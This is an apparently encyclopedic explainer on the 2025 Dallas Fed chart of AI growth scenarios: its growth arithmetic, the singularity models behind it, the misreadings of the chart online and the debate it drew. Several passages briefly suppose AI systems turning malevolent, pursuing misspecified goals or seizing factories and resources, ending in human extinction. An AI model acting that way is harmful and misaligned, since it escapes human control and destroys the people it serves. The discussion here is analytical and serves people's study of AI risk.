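# The Dallas Fed's 2025 chart of AI growth scenarios, from faster growth to human extinction

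## What the Dallas Fed article said in June 2025

Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* is a short article about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on the American economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published it on its website on 24 June 2025. Wynne and Derr thought it most reasonable to expect a small gain. AI might add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which would raise yearly output per American by a few thousand dollars by 2050. The article is known for its first chart, which plots this scenario alongside two more extreme ones. Output per person rises steeply in one as machines learn to produce everything, and drops to zero in the other because machines cause human extinction. Wynne and Derr gave neither extreme much weight, but those two lines made the chart go viral some months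 later.

### The Dallas Fed and its staff articles

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, sets short-term interest rates to keep prices stable and employment high. It has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, each with its own district. The Dallas Fed's district covers Texas and parts of Louisiana and New Mexico. The regional presidents attend meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which decides on interest rates, and rely on their own economists to prepare them. Wynne is one of those economists, and a vice president and associate director of research at the Dallas Fed. According to his staff profile, *Mark A. Wynne*, he joined the bank in 1989 and his duties have included advising its president before the committee's meetings. He has published on business cycles and the measurement of inflation. Derr is a research analyst in the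 same department.

Federal Reserve economists routinely study productivity. When workers produce more per hour, firms can pay them more without raising prices, so the St. Louis Fed asked in *How Does Productivity Affect Inflation, Jobs and Pay?* (2026) whether AI could help hold inflation down. AI also affects interest rates before any productivity gain arrives. The Minneapolis Fed found in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) that spending on data centres pushes rates up, although weaker housing investment offsets this for now.

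The article appeared in Dallas Fed Economics, a series for general readers. The Dallas Fed archive of the series includes articles on measures of underlying inflation, North American trade rules and bank deposits that use a blockchain. The Dallas Fed's catalogue record (2025) lists the article as a blog post, and it has no equations or technical appendix.

It was also the pair's second article on AI that month. *Will AI replace your job?* (Derr and Wynne, 2025), published on 3 June, considered whether AI would mostly help workers with their tasks or take the tasks over. Its subtitle gave a cautious answer, "Perhaps not in the next decade". This is very likely the "previous article" they mention on 24 June, where they say that productivity growth both destroys and creates jobs and that the scale of either is hard to predict.

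### GDP per capita, productivity and the singularity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP per capita is that value divided by the population, and Wynne and Derr use changes in it to approximate changes in living standards. The approximation is rough because it doesn't account for who receives the income and misses benefits that nobody pays for. 虎嗅网's *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the chart, gives the example of a reader who once bought an expensive encyclopaedia and now gets better answers from ChatGPT at almost no cost. The reader is better off, but measured GDP is lower by the price of the encyclopaedia.

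Productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. It is the main ingredient of GDP per capita but not the only one:

GDP per capita = output per hour × hours per worker × share of the population at work

Working hours cannot keep rising, and the share of people with jobs cannot exceed 100%, so over a century nearly all the growth has to come from the first term, productivity. Wynne and Derr therefore call productivity growth the most important single determinant of the long rise in living standards. Their own scenario implicitly assumes that AI leaves hours and employment roughly unchanged. Otherwise, an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth (a rise from, say, 1.9% a year to 2.2%) would not raise growth in GDP per capita by the same amount.

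The "technological singularity" is a supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes very fast and hard to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the idea. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* recounts that he expected technical change to become so rapid that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". In economic terms, growth would speed up as the singularity approached, with incomes rising faster each year than the year before. Kurzweil was reluctant to attach GDP forecasts to the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near*, though he had tried to quantify it in a 2001 essay.

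### The argument

Wynne and Derr start from the historical record, in which US GDP per capita grew by about 1.9% a year between 1870 and 2024. At that rate it doubles roughly every 37 years and multiplies about eighteenfold over the whole period. Two world wars, the Great Depression and the recession of 2007–09 did not permanently move it off this path. More importantly for the argument, the same is true of electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer, which people at the time thought at least as important as AI seems now.

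On one view, AI is the latest in a series of large inventions that the economy needs to keep growing at 1.9%, so a continuation of the trend already includes AI's contribution. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the same line as trend growth "with no AI effect", which differs slightly from Wynne and Derr's view that AI may be what sustains the trend.

Other economists in the Federal Reserve System classify AI similarly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) treat it as a candidate "general purpose technology". Such technologies spread widely, keep improving, lead to further inventions and raise productivity growth for many years. In a speech published in February 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), the speaker also groups AI with earlier general purpose technologies and expects its long-run effects to be strongly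 positive, though some workers may be harmed along the way.

The article then describes two singularity scenarios. In the benign one, machines grow smarter at an increasing rate until they can produce everything, and scarcity, the basic problem of economics, disappears. In the other, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence in the near future, the machines become malevolent and humanity eventually dies out. Wynne and Derr acknowledge that this is a stock theme of science fiction, but add that scientists in the field worry enough about it to call for guidelines on AI development. The word "malevolent" describes a narrower danger than the one those scientists usually worry about, which does not require malice. 虎嗅网 retells the story in the more common form, with a machine that does great damage while pursuing a goal slightly different from the one people meant to give it.

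The article says that, as of mid-2025, there is "little empirical evidence" that would justify putting much weight on either singularity story. It does not call these outcomes impossible or assign them a probability. How strongly the record since 1870 counts against a singularity depends on whether AI is like electricity and the computer. Those technologies took over particular kinds of work and left people to do the rest, including inventing the next technology. The singularity stories assume machines that do all of it, which have not existed at any time since 1870. The record does show that earlier predictions of a permanent break were wrong.

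Wynne and Derr describe a scenario with 0.3 extra percentage points of growth for ten years as "more reasonable". They took the number from the low end of a range estimated by economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, whose median estimate was five times higher. They call the resulting gain in 2050 "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

### Chart 1

The chart's horizontal axis runs from 1870 to 2050, with historical data up to 2024 and scenarios after that. Unlike a forecast, a scenario describes what could happen, with no claim about how likely it is. The vertical axis measures US GDP per capita. The article's text refers to dollars but does not give the axis's range or specify which year's prices are used.

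The orange trend line extends the historical growth of about 1.9% a year. The green modest-boost line runs just above it and shows the scenario that the authors preferred. The benign-singularity line is red and the extinction line is purple, and the authors call only these two "hypothetical" in the text. In the critical essay *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, reports that the chart is titled "AI Scenarios" and that the two extreme lines are labeled "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction". Richey describes them as separating from the other lines just after 2027, with the first rising off the top of the chart and the second plunging to zero.

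The height of the red line is less certain. 虎嗅网 says it rises toward about $500,000 per person, but that figure is second-hand and the text of the Dallas Fed article does not confirm it. The same commentary calls the extinction line green, while Wynne and Derr call it purple, perhaps because the commentary took the picture from the *Financial Times*, which had circulated the chart by then.

There is also a discrepancy of 0.1 percentage points over the green line, too small to see on a chart that also shows paths to infinity and zero. The article's text adds 0.3 points to growth, which would raise it from 1.9% to 2.2%. Moneywise gives the line as 2.1%, and Richey and 虎嗅网 both describe a boost of 0.2 points. Since these three accounts agree on the lower figure, it may well come from the chart's own labels, in which case the mismatch with the text is due to rounding or an error.

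### The rest of the article

More than half of the article comes after the singularity passage, and it concerns the present. Wynne and Derr first ask how many firms use AI. Most surveys put the share somewhere between 10% and 50%, with a clear upward trend, and their second chart collects the results. So wide a spread reflects in part whom each survey asked and how it worded the question: a firm in which one employee drafts emails with a chatbot could answer either way. Users of AI are disproportionately male, young and highly educated. The best-documented uses are programming, translation, writing and editing. (By mid-2026 adoption was growing fast, but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues report.)

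According to the article, most studies find that AI makes the people who use it significantly more productive. Some find larger gains for less experienced workers, perhaps because experienced workers already know what the AI would tell them. But employers can still want fewer beginners even when AI makes beginners more productive. A later Dallas Fed article reported that employment in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI had fallen by 1% since late 2022, with the fall concentrated among young workers. Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the bank, attributes the decline among workers under 25 to new entrants failing to find jobs, not to layoffs.

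Wynne and Derr then distinguish between AI giving productivity a one-time lift and AI raising the rate at which productivity grows. Suppose that every office adopts a tool that makes its staff 5% more productive. Growth is higher while the tool spreads, then returns to its old rate once everyone has it. Output stays 5% above its old path, but the gap stops growing. A lasting rise in the growth rate compounds, so the gap widens every year. Their preferred scenario is closer to the first case, because AI speeds up growth for only ten years. After that, the green line stays modestly above the orange one with no further boost from AI.

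They had reason to hope for more, because recent productivity growth has been poor. It was rapid in the decades after the Second World War, slowed in the early 1970s and stayed slow for about twenty years. Information technology helped revive it from the mid-1990s, but the revival ended around the time of the financial crisis. These swings hardly show in a line that covers 150 years, where even a boom that economists still study is only a slight bend.

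One explanation for the slow years is that ideas have become harder to find. Wynne and Derr cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors, which found that researchers' productivity was falling in many fields. The flow of new ideas is the number of researchers multiplied by what each of them discovers, so if each discovers less, a country must keep adding researchers to keep the flow steady. AI could change this by making discovery easier, which is the only way the article gives for AI to make growth permanently faster rather than provide a one-time lift.

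The article presented only thin evidence in June 2025 that AI speeds up the discovery of ideas. It mentions the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. It also cites AI co-scientist, a system Google released in February 2025 to help scientists produce hypotheses and research proposals, and press reports of companies using AI to find drugs and antibodies, which it calls anecdotal. The article still ends more hopefully than its green line suggests, concluding that AI could permanently raise the level of productivity and might also raise its growth rate if it speeds up the discovery of ideas.

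The chart has no line for the possibility that most interested Wynne and Derr in the second half of the article, a moderate but lasting acceleration through cheaper research. Such a line would run somewhere in the large empty space between the green and red lines.

### The disclaimer and the November revision

The article ends with a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and should not be attributed to the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System. Such disclaimers are routine, and Carollo and colleagues attach a similar one to their paper, which belongs to a series that the Board circulates "to stimulate discussion and critical comment". The chart is therefore not a Federal Reserve forecast, as it is commonly described. Two staff members drew it up, and two of its lines illustrate outcomes they thought poorly supported.

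On 16 November 2026, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, described three paths of his own for an economy with AI, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In another, growth is also strong, but automation pushes unemployment up. He also allowed for a fall in share prices. Warsh too stressed that these were illustrations, not forecasts.

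Wynne and Derr's article has changed once since publication. According to a note dated 10 November 2025, the revised version includes three linked references to earlier work, but the note does not list them. The links could be attached to several phrases in the opening pages. In one, Wynne and Derr remark that "many other researchers" have noticed how steady growth has been. In another, they mention, without naming any, that economists have explored the implications of both extreme scenarios. Chad Jones of Stanford has done work of this kind. Stanford's business school reports his calculation that growth of 10% a year would multiply incomes more than fiftyfold in 40 years, a period in which US GDP per capita has lately only doubled. It is not known whether Wynne and Derr had Jones in mind.

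## What each of the four lines assumes

Compound growth is enough to reproduce the two moderate lines. The benign-singularity line depends on a theory of how machines could make growth accelerate. The extinction line is hard to define because GDP per capita has no obvious value once nobody is alive.

### The two moderate lines

On the orange trend line, output per person grows 1.9% a year and reaches about 1.63 times its 2024 level in 2050 (1.019 to the power of 26). The green modest-boost line assumes 2.2% growth for ten years and 1.9% for the other sixteen, so it reaches about 1.68 times the 2024 level, or about 3% more than the trend. That gap equals about a year and a half of growth at the usual pace, so with the modest boost Americans would reach the trend's 2050 living standard around the middle of 2048.

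The dollar value of that 3% depends on which year's prices the chart uses. US GDP in 2024 was about $29 trillion, according to the national accounts figure in Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. That is roughly $85,000 for each of some 340 million people at 2024 prices, or nearer $65,000 in mid-2010s prices. The table shows the 2050 gain from both starting points.

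| Extra growth per year, for ten years | GDP per capita in 2050, relative to trend | Gain, starting from $65,000 | Gain, starting from $85,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | +2% | $2,100 | $2,700 |
| 0.3 points | +3% | $3,200 | $4,100 |
| 1.5 points | +16% | $16,700 | $21,800 |
| 3.0 points | +34% | $35,700 | $46,700 |

A 0.3-point boost comes to "a few thousand dollars" in either set of prices. Moneywise puts the gain at about $2,900 per person, which fits a 0.3-point boost from a starting level near $60,000 or a 0.2-point boost from a starting level near $90,000.

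The lower rows show how much the result depends on the choice of 0.3. The green line would end about a sixth above the trend with Goldman Sachs's central estimate of 1.5 points, and about a third above it with the top of the range. Either gap would be easy to see on a chart without the two singularity lines.

### Where the 0.3 points came from

The range comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published in March 2023. They used a database that lists the work activities in more than 900 American occupations and rates the difficulty of each on a seven-point scale. They judged that AI could take over 13 of the 39 activities, up to a difficulty of 4, and excluded jobs done mostly outdoors or by hand. On these assumptions, AI could automate about a quarter of all work.

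To turn this share into growth, they assumed that AI would fully displace about 7% of workers, most of whom would find new, slightly less productive jobs. Another 63% would keep their jobs and get more done, at a rate taken from studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Spread over ten years, these effects added about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, roughly the size of the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, but this delay hardly matters for the chart, since a ten-year boost that ends before 2050 leaves the same percentage gap whenever it starts.

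The 0.3 figure comes from the most pessimistic of the paper's nine scenarios, a "much less powerful AI" that can only handle tasks up to difficulty 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point. With AI that can handle difficulty 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care across all US hospitals, the boost is 2.9 points. Slower adoption that spreads the gains over thirty years cuts the yearly boost to a third of the baseline.

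Wynne and Derr call 1.5 points the median estimate, but Hatzius and colleagues call it their baseline, and the median of their nine scenarios is 1.3. The low end of the range assumes that AI stays weak, though by mid-2025 AI models could already do much harder work than skimming an article. Hatzius and colleagues attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so the low end is not a cautious forecast in any statistical sense.

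There are better reasons for a low number. Firms may not reorganise to use AI even where it can do a task, and the savings on each task may be small. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reasons this way, and 虎嗅网 reports his estimate of at most 0.05 to 0.06 points a year. This suggests that 0.3 is high, although his figure is not directly comparable with Goldman's estimate for output per hour because it measures total factor productivity, the growth that remains after accounting for hours worked and capital.

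Goldman's own forecasts were also far below its 2023 baseline. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Briggs and Kodnani put the boost to US growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecast productivity growth of 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, including AI's contribution. It put economy-wide productivity growth before the pandemic at only 1.2% a year. The productivity forecast resembles the orange line more than the green one, and it fits the view that growth will stay at its historical rate only because of AI.

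### Growth of 2.2% or 2.1%

Readers report a 2.1% label on the chart, which is hard to reconcile with a boost of 0.3 points to a 1.9% trend. The label can't be an average over the whole period to 2050, because ten years at 2.2% and sixteen at 1.9% average about 2.0%. Rounding could explain it only if the trend and the boost were both near the lowest values that round to 1.9% and 0.3 points, say 1.86% and 0.26 points.

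The 0.3 points may also refer to output per hour, and the label to output per person. If AI added 0.3 points a year to growth in output per hour but cut hours per person by 0.1% a year, growth in GDP per capita would rise by only 0.2 points. AI would have to cause the fall in hours, because an ageing population would lower the orange line too. Wynne and Derr don't mention this adjustment, so a mistake in the label or the text is at least as likely. The difference comes to about $1,000 per person in 2050 if the starting level is $65,000.

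### The benign-singularity line

Wynne and Derr give no model for the red line, but the $500,000 per person that 虎嗅网 reports allows a rough estimate of the growth it would require. Starting from $65,000 per person, the American economy would reach that level in about 108 years at 1.9% annual growth, 21 years at 10% and 8 years at 30%. Reaching it in 2050 would require average growth of about 8.2% a year.

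In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates, because rates that look small imply very large changes. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, and 16.6% multiplies it by ten. By that standard, 8.2% a year for a quarter of a century would be extraordinary, though well short of the 30% that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* treats as the strict threshold for explosive growth. The steepness of the red line is a stronger assumption than the level it reaches. If it left the trend in 2027, as Richey describes, and reached $500,000 by 2035, growth between those years would have to average about 28% a year.

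Growth theory offers two ways for this to happen, and Trammell and Korinek review both. One is for machines to replace workers in producing goods. At present machines and workers complement each other: a bakery that buys a second oven without hiring another baker gets little extra bread. Machines can multiply quickly but workers can't, so labour is the bottleneck, and growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. Machines able to do all the work would remove the bottleneck. In the simplest case,

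Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers and B the output of each worker. A is then the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose that A is 0.4, that owners reinvest half of what the machines produce and that 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by 15% a year (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05), and output soon grows at about the same rate, without a single new invention. If inventions also raise A, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

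Trammell and Korinek calculate that automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold even if land, whose supply is fixed, received 5% of income. Natural resources receive less than that. They are less sure who would benefit. In most versions of the model, labour's share of income falls towards zero, while wages may rise or fall. The red line shows average output, so it could rise steeply even if people who live on wages gained little. Wynne and Derr's description of a world without scarcity therefore also assumes that people who own no machines get a share of what the machines produce.

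### How a growth curve can turn vertical

The other route is for machines to do the research. Better technology then produces more or better artificial researchers, who improve the technology further. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduce this feedback to one equation, which with a constant c for the initial speed is

dA/dt = cA^(1+φ)

Here A is the level of technology, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^φ. When φ is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially, which makes it very large in time but never infinite. When φ is positive, every advance raises the growth rate. The solution, with A₀ as the starting level, is

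A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φct)^(−1/φ)

The expression in the first bracket reaches zero at the date 1/(φcA₀^φ), and there A becomes infinite. With A₀ = 1, c = 0.02 and φ = 0.5, this takes 100 years:

| Year | Level with steady 2% growth (φ = 0) | Level with φ = 0.5 | Growth rate with φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 6.0 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |
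| 100 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

The first doubling takes about 29 years, the next 21, then 15, then 10. Each takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Under steady growth, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many can't fit into any finite period.

Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, which full automation of production can cause, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. A line that leaves the top of a chart could show either type, or steady growth at a very high rate. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the Type II equation must stop applying before the date when output would become infinite.

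The example also turns vertical too late for the Dallas Fed's chart, around 2124. For that to happen by 2050 with the same initial growth of 2%, φ would have to be about 1.9, so that each doubling of technology almost quadrupled the growth rate. If φ stayed at 0.5, growth would have to jump to nearly 8% at once.

The key question is whether φ is positive. Bloom and his coauthors documented that ideas are getting harder to find, which pushes φ down. Trammell and Korinek express the question as a ratio between the returns to adding researchers and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If people are still needed to produce goods and the population is constant, automated research leads to a vertical curve only when the ratio exceeds 1. Bloom's estimate for the whole economy is about one third, too low to sustain even steady exponential growth. In semiconductors it is about 5, and in software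 it also seems to be above 1. Research on computing could therefore accelerate explosively while the rest of technology did not, and the effect on GDP would depend on how much computing can improve everything else. Automating production as well makes an explosion much easier to get, because machines then build the equipment that the research needs.

Aghion and colleagues are cautious about how much computing can raise economic growth. When different kinds of work are all essential, output depends mainly on the kinds that improve slowly. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these slow-improving tasks weak links and argue that they limit the growth explosion.

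Moll and Imas accept that even an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they list its other assumptions. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending their money on what machines make. If automated goods become very cheap and buyers turn to live performance or personal care, rapid growth in the automated sector adds less and less to GDP growth. Firms must also expect enough customers to justify the investment, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.

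William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, tested the idea against data in a 2021 paper. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, he defined an economic singularity as the point at which information technology and AI "cross some boundary, after which economic growth will rise rapidly". This is narrower than the usual idea of a technological singularity because it concerns growth, not whether machines are more intelligent than people. He tested for six signs, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital and a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock. He concluded that "the economic singularity is not near".

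The lack of warning signs in economic data partly supports the small weight Wynne and Derr gave to the red line. Trammell and Korinek note that if the explosion started in automated research, the theory predicts little advance warning in economic statistics. The lack of signs is better evidence against a gradual takeover of production, which should show up in investment and income shares well before the curve turns upward.

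### The extinction line

The purple line falls to zero, but readers online have objected that it should rise. If machines keep producing while people die, the output is divided among fewer people and GDP per capita goes up. With output constant at $29 trillion, a fall in the US population from 340 million to one million would raise GDP per capita from $85,000 to $29 million. With one survivor it would be $29 trillion, and with none it would be undefined. On this reasoning, the purple line should climb past the red one and stop at extinction.

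GDP counts goods and services produced for human use, so machines that make more machines for their own purposes add nothing to it. If humans went extinct, there would be no buyers, owners or prices, and total GDP would be zero however much the factories produced. Trammell and Korinek likewise describe such a catastrophe as a complete end to economic activity. But the line shows GDP per person, and zero output divided by zero people is undefined.

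The reply works better for the period before extinction. National accounts include investment, so a company's robot factory counts towards GDP as long as people own the company. If machines seize the factories and divert power, land and materials from human needs, the factories' output is no longer part of the human economy, and the rest of that economy may shrink faster than the population. If production for people fell by 90% while half of them were still alive, GDP per capita would fall by 80%. A line heading towards zero can describe this kind of collapse. It does not fit a sudden extinction, such as one from an engineered disease, because GDP per capita might then hardly change, or even rise, until the series ended.

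The purple line also leaves out any boom before extinction. In Wynne and Derr's account, machines overtake human intelligence before they turn on people. Machines that capable could raise output a great deal in the meantime, so the purple line could follow the red one upward for years and then break off. The fall to zero can depict the human economy collapsing or symbolize the end of humanity, but it cannot measure living standards after extinction, when there would be no population to divide GDP by. A chart of total GDP would have shown the same outcome without that problem.

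## How the chart spread, and the dispute over it, from October 2025 to mid-2026

The chart did not draw wide attention until about four months after publication. The AI news site AIgazine reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared it online around October 2025, and that Chubby (@kimmonismus), an AI commentary account, also highlighted it. Moneywise also says Clark shared the chart. Neither outlet quotes or dates his post, so his view of the chart is unclear. The Dallas Fed revised the article on 10 November but did not say whether the attention had prompted the revision.

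The chart spread a second time in February 2026, in a version from the *Financial Times*. The reports of this version are second-hand and don't identify the newspaper's article or its author. One is gentic.news' *FT's AI Risk Chart Sparks Debate* (2026), dated 26 February, which quotes a post by the same Chubby account. Another is *这可能是预测历史上最像三体的一幅图了* (2026), from the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Its title means roughly "This may be the most *Three-Body*-like chart in the history of forecasting", a reference to Liu Cixin's novel about an alien threat to humanity.

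Investors were already interested in such scenarios. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reported that a 7,000-word essay about a hypothetical AI crash was spreading quickly that same week. In the essay, AI displaces workers, who can't repay their loans, and stocks fall by 38%. The post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day.

The financial press then covered the chart. Moneywise published its explainer on 9 May and Huxiu its commentary on 9 June. In *Fortune* on 8 July, *AI's productivity gains are years away* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Jim Reid, Deutsche Bank's head of macro and thematic research, had pointed to the Dallas Fed's scenarios while discussing government debt. Reid had used the chart before, in a note to clients that Moneywise quotes.

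### Misreadings

The account Chubby described the *Financial Times* version as a graph that gives humanity a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of abundance. It found it most interesting that such a graph "does not come from a slop blog but from the Financial Times". The percentages may have been a joke, but gentic.news took them seriously and suggested that they might reflect a survey of AI researchers. gentic.news also credited the chart to the newspaper and did not mention Wynne and Derr.

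The original chart has no such percentages. If extinction and abundance each had a 50% chance, the orange and green lines would have none, yet Wynne and Derr preferred the green line. The mistake is easy to make from the picture alone, because two lines that leave the same point in opposite directions look equally likely. In a 2023 AI Impacts poll of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Moneywise, the median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at only 5%.

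AIgazine made a different error when it wrote that the Fed was "openly modeling" both exponential growth and catastrophic decline. Wynne and Derr used no model for the red and purple lines that show these extremes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses equations to turn an assumed pace of AI progress into paths for GDP, wages and unemployment. A reader who doubts one of its results can trace it to an assumption and change it, which isn't possible with the red and purple lines.

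AIgazine also told its readers that the Federal Reserve "doesn't publish speculative fiction", and took the two lines as a warning from the Fed. Many others have attributed the chart to "the Fed" despite the article's disclaimer. Moneywise prints the disclaimer near the top but still concludes that "the Fed's own chart is telling you to slow down". Rogelberg calls the scenarios "data" that show three outcomes for AI, which makes the scenarios sound like measurements.

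The nearest the article has come to official recognition is a footnote in a speech by Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, on 17 February 2026, a few days before the *Financial Times* version spread. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), he said that predictions about AI "range from the utopian to the apocalyptic", and cited Wynne and Derr as an example of how widely opinions vary. He did not endorse any of the lines on their chart, and he noted that he was speaking only for himself.

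Some coverage also got the modest line wrong. Moneywise correctly says that 0.3 percentage points is the low end of Goldman Sachs's range, but then writes that the chart "leans on the optimistic end" of it. Huxiu reports that the Dallas Fed considers this line the best supported by evidence, but Wynne and Derr only called it more reasonable than the extremes.

### Richey's criticism

Richey accepts the orange and green lines but objects to the other two, which he calls "stories with axes". He argues that they are neither risk models nor simulations of rare events, and that a central bank that prints them lends its authority to a belief popular in Silicon Valley. He thinks institutions such as the Fed should discipline cultural myths rather than amplify them. He fears that belief will turn into policy once official documents adopt the language of investors' pitches.

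He is right that no calculation supports the extreme lines, but he omits that Wynne and Derr dismissed them in the text, and he treats a staff article as a statement by policymakers. His position is also close to theirs. He expects AI to affect the economy slowly, more like the spreadsheet than the steam engine, and he thinks the chart's real lesson is 150 years of growth at 1.9%, the same observation that opens Wynne and Derr's article.

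The evidence he gives against a singularity is weaker than his point about authority. He notes that unemployment and the distribution of income have hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared. That is evidence against the view that the economy has already changed beyond recognition, but it is much weaker evidence against scenarios that depart from the trend only after 2027.

The chart's reception supports Richey's worry about authority. Chubby was impressed because the source was the *Financial Times*, and AIgazine because it was the Federal Reserve. In both cases the publisher's reputation gave the extreme lines a weight that Wynne and Derr had explicitly withheld. Charts circulate without the text around them, so the caution needed to be in the chart itself. A label such as "illustration only, not a forecast" on each extreme line would have been easy to add. The more serious part of Richey's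 prediction was that the chart would influence policy, and there is no sign of that so far.

### A joke about gods and ashes, and a missing bust

Huxiu reports an unnamed reader's joke that we either become gods, become ashes or earn 0.2% more a year, and that somebody calls this a forecast. The complaint is fair if the chart is a forecast, because lines that cover every outcome from zero to infinity can never turn out wrong. However, Wynne and Derr did commit to one line, which could be wrong. The joke also makes the modest boost sound smaller than it is, because ten years of it would leave incomes about 2% higher for good.

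None of the chart's four lines shows an AI boom that fails, and Reid objects to that omission. In the client note that Moneywise quotes, he says AI could be "a damp squib" if the AI bubble bursts or slowly deflates and productivity gains are negligible.

Whether the orange line covers this case depends on what would have happened without AI. If growth would have stayed at 1.9% anyway, negligible gains from AI leave the economy on the orange line, and a crash along the way might hardly show. But if the economy needs AI just to keep growing at 1.9%, a possibility that Barr also raises in a footnote, a failure of AI would put growth below the trend. If growth slipped to 1.4% a year, GDP per capita in 2050 would be about 12% below the orange line, a gap four times as large as the one between the orange line and the green line above it.

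So Reid identified a real omission, and it matters for government debt, which becomes easier to carry when the economy grows faster than the debt. Rogelberg reports that Reid's hopeful case is a "productivity miracle" that lets countries grow into debts they could not otherwise sustain. In the bad case, interest rates rise without the miracle. Reid expects AI to push up inflation in the short and medium term, and thinks firms will need years to get the full benefit from it. The chart's only bad outcome is extinction, so it doesn't help an investor who worries about higher interest rates without a productivity miracle.

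### The case for charting an unlikely disaster

Defenders of the chart usually begin by distinguishing a scenario from a forecast. The Federal Reserve relies on this distinction every year, when it tests whether large banks would survive a severe recession that it does not expect. An unlikely outcome can deserve attention if the loss would be large enough, which is the idea behind the term "tail risk". The essay that Axios described had a similar justification, since its authors hoped to prepare readers better for such risks.

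Few people have defended the Dallas Fed's chart this way under their own names. Huxiu published the defence in an article that was reposted from a research group's WeChat account and names no individual author. The article calls the chart honest, dismisses the 0.2% line as a placebo for Wall Street and officials, and says the extreme lines are the real danger. It also says the Dallas Fed included extinction to hint that economists must now count it among the risks to the economy. Wynne and Derr gave a simpler reason, which was that discussions of AI sometimes include such scenarios.

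The economist Chad Jones has worked out a more careful version of the argument, though not in defence of the chart. He presented it at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on 2 September 2025, before the chart became popular. His talk, *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), starts from the "value of a statistical life", a figure that government agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety. It does not put a price on any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a risk that kills one of them on average, together they would pay $10 million to save one life, which is about the value American agencies use.

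Now suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. For each person, avoiding that risk is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

which is more than a year's GDP per capita, about $90,000. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, spreads the sum over two decades, which comes to about 5% of GDP a year. He compares this with Covid-19, where the risk of death was about 0.3% and the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce it. The calculation counts only people alive today. Future generations would make the loss larger.

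By the same arithmetic, a small chance of the purple line can outweigh the green line. Starting from $85,000 per person in 2024, the modest boost would give the average American a total of about $73,000 in extra output by 2050, without discounting later years. An extinction risk of about 0.7% would cancel that gain. GDP per capita is also a poor measure of the loss from extinction. At $90,000 a year, someone with forty years left to live would lose $3.6 million of output, just over a third of the $10 million.

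Jones calls the calculation incomplete because it gives the value of removing the risk entirely, and nobody knows how much risk a given amount of money would remove. The 1% risk is also an assumption. He proposes spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, which is much less than 5% of GDP but about a hundred times his rough guess at current spending. That is about $300 per American a year, or $6,000 over twenty years, which would be worth paying if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.06 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.94%.

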